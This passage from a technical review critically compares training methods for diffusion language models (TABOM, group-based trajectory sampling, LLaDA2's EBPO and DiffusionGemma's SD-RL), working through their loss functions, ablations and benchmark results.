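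TABOM may involve a form of reward. For Dream, only about 5,100 mathematics trajectories and 3,800 programming trajectories were "valid". Chen and colleagues do not define the term, but they describe the trajectories as demonstrations of the model's correct generation process. The share of valid mathematics trajectories, about 42%, is also close to Dream's score of 39.8% on MATH-500. If "valid" means correct, the selection works like a reward of 0 or 1, and TABOM resembles one round of reinforcement learning that ignores failed answers.

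### TABOM's ranking objective

TABOM starts from a partly masked text $x$ that the decoder visited and looks at the next $W$ tokens it committed, normally 32. The loss has two parts:

$$\mathcal{L}=-\frac{1}{W}\sum_{k}\log p_\theta(y_k\mid x,q)+\frac{\lambda}{N}\sum_{(r,s)}\max\big(0,\;h_r-h_s+\gamma\big)$$

The first part trains the model to predict those tokens. The second part covers all $N=W(W-1)/2$ pairs in which the decoder committed position $r$ before position $s$, or 496 pairs when $W$ is 32. $h_r$ is the model's entropy at position $r$ just before the decoder committed it, $\gamma$ is a margin and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the ranking. A pair adds no loss if $h_r$ is at least $\gamma$ lower than $h_s$. With $\gamma=0.2$, $h_r=0.5$ and $h_s=0.6$, the pair adds 0.1. Lowering $h_r$ to 0.4 or raising $h_s$ to 0.7 removes the penalty.

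The ranking comes from a model of the decoder's behaviour. Chen and colleagues assume that the decoder reaches sets of visible positions according to a Boltzmann distribution, in which the probability of a set $U$ is proportional to $\exp(-\beta\sum_{r\in U}h_r)$. Computing this probability would require a sum over every possible set, but the sum cancels when we compare two sets that differ in only one token. The set with the lower-entropy token is then more probable.

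This assumes that an earlier token is always easier than a later one, which need not be true. When the decoder writes "New" and then "York" in the example from the first section, the entropies are 0.69 and 0.50, because the first word settles the second. The pair gets a penalty of 0.39 even though this decoding order is normal. The model could reduce the penalty by favouring one city from the start, which would make its answers less varied. Chen and colleagues write that TABOM expands the model's knowledge boundary, but they report no pass@k at larger $k$, so the claim remains untested.

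### What the decoding order adds

The gains were smaller in the other three experiments. The table shows the change in average accuracy from the untrained model, first on the subject used in training and then on held-out tasks. dInfer, an earlier method, trains the model to jump between two points on its own trajectory.

| Model and subject | Reference answers | Own answers, random masks | dInfer | TABOM |
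|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dream, programming | +4.5 / −15.6 | +1.1 / +0.9 | +2.4 / +0.4 | +5.2 / +0.6 |
| LLaDA, programming | −0.2 / −1.5 | +1.6 / +0.1 | +2.4 / +0.8 | +3.7 / +1.4 |
| Dream, mathematics | −1.9 / −3.2 | +0.3 / +1.8 | +1.4 / +1.2 | +2.1 / +2.2 |
| LLaDA, mathematics | −1.3 / −3.2 | −0.3 / +0.8 | +0.5 / +1.5 | +1.6 / +1.7 |

TABOM had the largest gain on the trained subject in every row, but its lead on held-out tasks is less convincing. After training on mathematics, Dream's HumanEval score rose by 5.9 points with TABOM and by 5.3 points with random masks on the same answers.

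An ablation on Dream's mathematics training separates the masks from the ranking:

| Training on the model's own answers | GSM8K | MATH-500 | HumanEval | MBPP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random masks | 82.0 | 39.8 | 57.9 | 58.6 |
| Masks from the trajectory | 82.5 | 40.4 | 56.8 | 58.8 |
| Masks from the trajectory and ranking (TABOM) | 84.3 | 41.1 | 58.5 | 59.2 |

The middle row shows the basic form of inference-aligned training, which made almost no difference. The ranking added 1.8 points on GSM8K, little more than one standard error of the difference between two scores. By contrast, when Wang and colleagues fine-tuned Dream-7B on a larger model's solutions, training that followed the decoding order scored 9.3 points higher on MATH-500 than random masking with the same computation. Those solutions contained reasoning that Dream had not produced itself. Alignment may help a model absorb new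 material but add little when the model trains on solutions it produced itself.

The ranking also needs a suitable window size. GSM8K accuracy fell from 84.1% with a 32-token window to 82.8% with 64 tokens and 75.4% with 256, the last of which is below the untrained model's accuracy. Tokens committed far apart depend on very different amounts of context, so comparing their entropies adds noise.

To support the claim that better alignment caused the gains, Chen and colleagues measured how much entropy varied across the masked positions at each step. TABOM had the highest variance on every benchmark. But the ranking loss directly pushes entropies apart, so this mainly confirms that training had the intended effect on entropy. The increase in variance also doesn't match the gain in accuracy. On HumanEval, the variance rose from 0.04 to 0.71 for Dream and only from 1.53 to 1.90 for LLaDA, while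 accuracy rose by about 7 points for both.

The results call for caution for two reasons. Chen and colleagues chose the best checkpoint for every method, but for TABOM they also chose the margin and ranking strength from six combinations for each task. On GSM8K, LLaDA scored between 77.2% and 78.6% with those combinations, compared with 76.1% before training. The second reason is that all 20 scores for T3D, another method in the paper's main comparisons, are midway between the scores for dInfer and for random masks on the model's own answers, apart from rounding. Separate training runs would almost never produce this pattern, so the T3D scores are not usable evidence.

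TABOM's best gain on GSM8K with LLaDA was 2.5 points, while PACT and JustGRPO each gained about 10. This fits the view that reward, applied over many rounds of fresh rollouts, contributes much more than alignment alone. But the experiments differ in their questions, answer lengths and amounts of training. A fair test would use the same trajectories with and without a reward, and also repeat TABOM with newly generated answers.

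### Aligned trajectories from reference answers

A model can also train in an order close to its own decoding order without generating the answers. *Inference-Aligned SFT for Diffusion LLMs via Group-based Trajectory Sampling* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) uses an initial model to sort the tokens of the reference answer into ordered groups, by how much context the model needs to predict each token confidently. Training then reveals the tokens group by group.

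Group-based Trajectory Sampling consistently scored higher than standard fine-tuning on Sudoku, Countdown and Trip Planning. As in PUMA, the visible tokens are always correct, so the model trains on tokens revealed in a realistic order but not on its own mistakes. The method can teach solutions that the model would never have sampled, which neither TABOM nor reinforcement learning can do directly.

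It could also cause the forgetting that Chen and colleagues saw when training on reference answers. Their experiments don't settle this, because they combined reference answers only with random masks. Training on reference answers in the model's preferred order, then testing the model on other subjects, would show whether matching that order reduces forgetting.

### Reinforcement learning in the LLaDA2 series

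Ant Group's LLaDA2 models are masked diffusion models with 16 billion and 100 billion parameters. In *LLaDA2.0*, Bie, Cao and colleagues (2025) converted them from autoregressive models and finished training them with supervised fine-tuning and DPO, which trains on pairs of better and worse answers. *LLaDA2.1* added reinforcement learning, using a method called EBPO.

EBPO resembles ESPO but works block by block. It corrupts the finished answer at several noise levels and combines the results with fixed weights, so it does not follow the recorded decoding order. The paper does not define the reward.

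LLaDA2.1 also changed the decoder, which can now replace a committed token if the model becomes confident in a different one. These are the averages over 33 benchmarks:

| Model | Setting | 16B: score / tokens per pass | 100B: score / tokens per pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA2.0 | Standard | 63.4 / 2.6 | 72.4 / 3.1 |
| LLaDA2.1 | Quality | 63.9 / 3.1 | 73.5 / 3.6 |
| LLaDA2.1 | Speed | 62.1 / 5.3 | 72.3 / 5.9 |

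The new version is slightly better in one setting and about twice as fast in the other. It added reinforcement learning and token editing together, and the paper gives no scores from just before the reinforcement learning stage, so the effect of reinforcement learning alone is unknown. The paper does show that reinforcement learning can run on a 100-billion-parameter diffusion model. The model card for the next version, inclusionAI's *LLaDA2.2 flash*, describes a variant of EBPO that trains the editing itself, with rewards from multi-turn tool-use tasks.

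### DiffusionGemma replaces tokens with random ones

DiffusionGemma corrupts text by replacing tokens with others drawn uniformly from a vocabulary of 262,000, rather than with masks, according to the *DiffusionGemma Technical Report* (2026). Google DeepMind built it from Gemma 4 26B A4B, an autoregressive model that uses 3.8 billion of its 25.2 billion parameters for each token.

The decoder works on a canvas of 256 tokens, which plays the role of a block. It starts with random tokens and repeats the following steps:

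1. The network predicts all 256 tokens, using the current canvas and its own previous predictions.
2. The decoder samples a token at every position and ranks the positions from lowest to highest entropy.
3. It accepts a token if the entropies of the positions ranked before it add up to at most 0.1. With entropies of 0.03, 0.04, 0.05 and 0.06, it accepts the first three.
4. It fills all other positions with new random tokens.

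The decoder stops when the average entropy is at most 0.005 and the most likely tokens are the same in two consecutive steps, or after 48 steps. It takes about 12 steps on average. Once a canvas is finished, its tokens stay fixed.

Until then, an accepted token can still change, so the model can correct its own errors, which the standard decoder for LLaDA cannot do. The model also has no masks marking the undecided positions, so it has to infer which visible tokens are reliable. Because tokens no longer become permanent step by step along a decoding trajectory, the formulas behind TraceRL and PACT, which multiply the probabilities of newly committed tokens, would have to be changed to apply here.

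### Reward and distillation in one stage

The first training stage is supervised and corrupts each canvas at a random noise level. The second, called SD-RL, combines reinforcement learning with sampler distillation, which trains the model to get similar results in fewer decoding steps. The current model acts as its own teacher and generates trajectories with a high step limit. A joint objective then uses these trajectories to increase the reward and shorten decoding. The training questions, adapted from those for Gemma 4, cover helpfulness, mathematics, programming and instruction following.

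The *DiffusionGemma Technical Report* omits most of the details needed for a comparison with the earlier methods. It does not specify the rewards, the policy update, the distillation loss, or how the objective balances reward against speed. The trajectories come from the model's own decoder, but the report does not specify whether the update uses the decoder's intermediate canvases or new corruptions of the finished text. Readers therefore cannot tell whether SD-RL is inference-aligned in the basic sense.

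Reinforcement learning raised the average score on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, and LiveCodeBench-v6 by 10 points over the supervised model. It also raised the number of tokens per forward pass from 5 to nearly 20 and made answers about half as long. With a limit of 48 steps, the supervised model often began to repeat one token, and fixing this accounts for part of the improvement. In one example, the supervised model found the right answer to a physics question and then wrote closing parentheses until it ran out of space.

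The report doesn't include a model trained with only the reward or only the distillation, so it doesn't show how much each contributed to the 10 points. Distillation alone could have removed many of the repetitions, and reward training alone could have provided some of the speed, since TraceRL and JustGRPO also made models more confident.

The speedup here also comes from greater confidence. As SD-RL lowers the model's entropy, the decoder stops sooner, and the next round of training uses shorter trajectories. Longer training kept making the model faster even after the reward stopped rising. The lower entropy raises the same concern about variety as in the 8-billion-parameter results, but the report gives no pass@k at larger $k$ that could settle it.

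### Beyond the trained decoder and tasks

DiffusionGemma can also generate text one token at a time, from left to right, with the same weights. This mode scored higher than the diffusion decoder on most benchmarks, though still below the original Gemma 4. Tau2 Retail tests models on customer-service tasks that require tools.

| Benchmark | DiffusionGemma, diffusion | DiffusionGemma, left to right | Gemma 4 |
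|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2026 | 69.1 | 84.2 | 88.3 |
| GPQA-Diamond | 73.2 | 79.8 | 82.3 |
| LiveCodeBench-v6 | 69.1 | 71.4 | 77.1 |
| GSM8K | 96.3 | 96.6 | 96.7 |
| Tau2 Retail | 71.5 | 75.4 | 85.5 |

The diffusion decoder produced about 1,480 tokens per second, compared with 204 for left-to-right decoding. The model scored higher when decoding from left to right, an order that SD-RL did not use for its trajectories. This is not evidence that the training carried over to that order, because Gemma 4 had already learned to write from left to right. The report gives no left-to-right scores from before SD-RL, so they could have risen or fallen during that stage.

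The same gap affects the held-out tasks. The report gives scores from before and after SD-RL only for GPQA-Diamond and LiveCodeBench, and only as an average of the two. The trained subjects included programming, but the report does not list science questions among them, so separate scores might have shown whether the gain extended to a new subject. For the other benchmarks, the comparison with Gemma 4 mixes the effects of the conversion to diffusion, the supervised stage and SD-RL.

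Supervised fine-tuning on Sudoku made DiffusionGemma much more accurate and faster without a reward or recorded trajectories, though it did need correct solutions. Before this training, the model solved none of the full-sized 9×9 puzzles, partly because it failed to follow the format. In the example shown, it wrote a wrong grid in its reasoning and gave no final answer. Fine-tuning with LoRA, which trained about 8 million parameters on randomly corrupted solutions, raised accuracy to 84.4% and cut the average number of steps from 41 to 11. Similar fine-tuning on medical questions, however, raised the average number of steps from 18 to 32.
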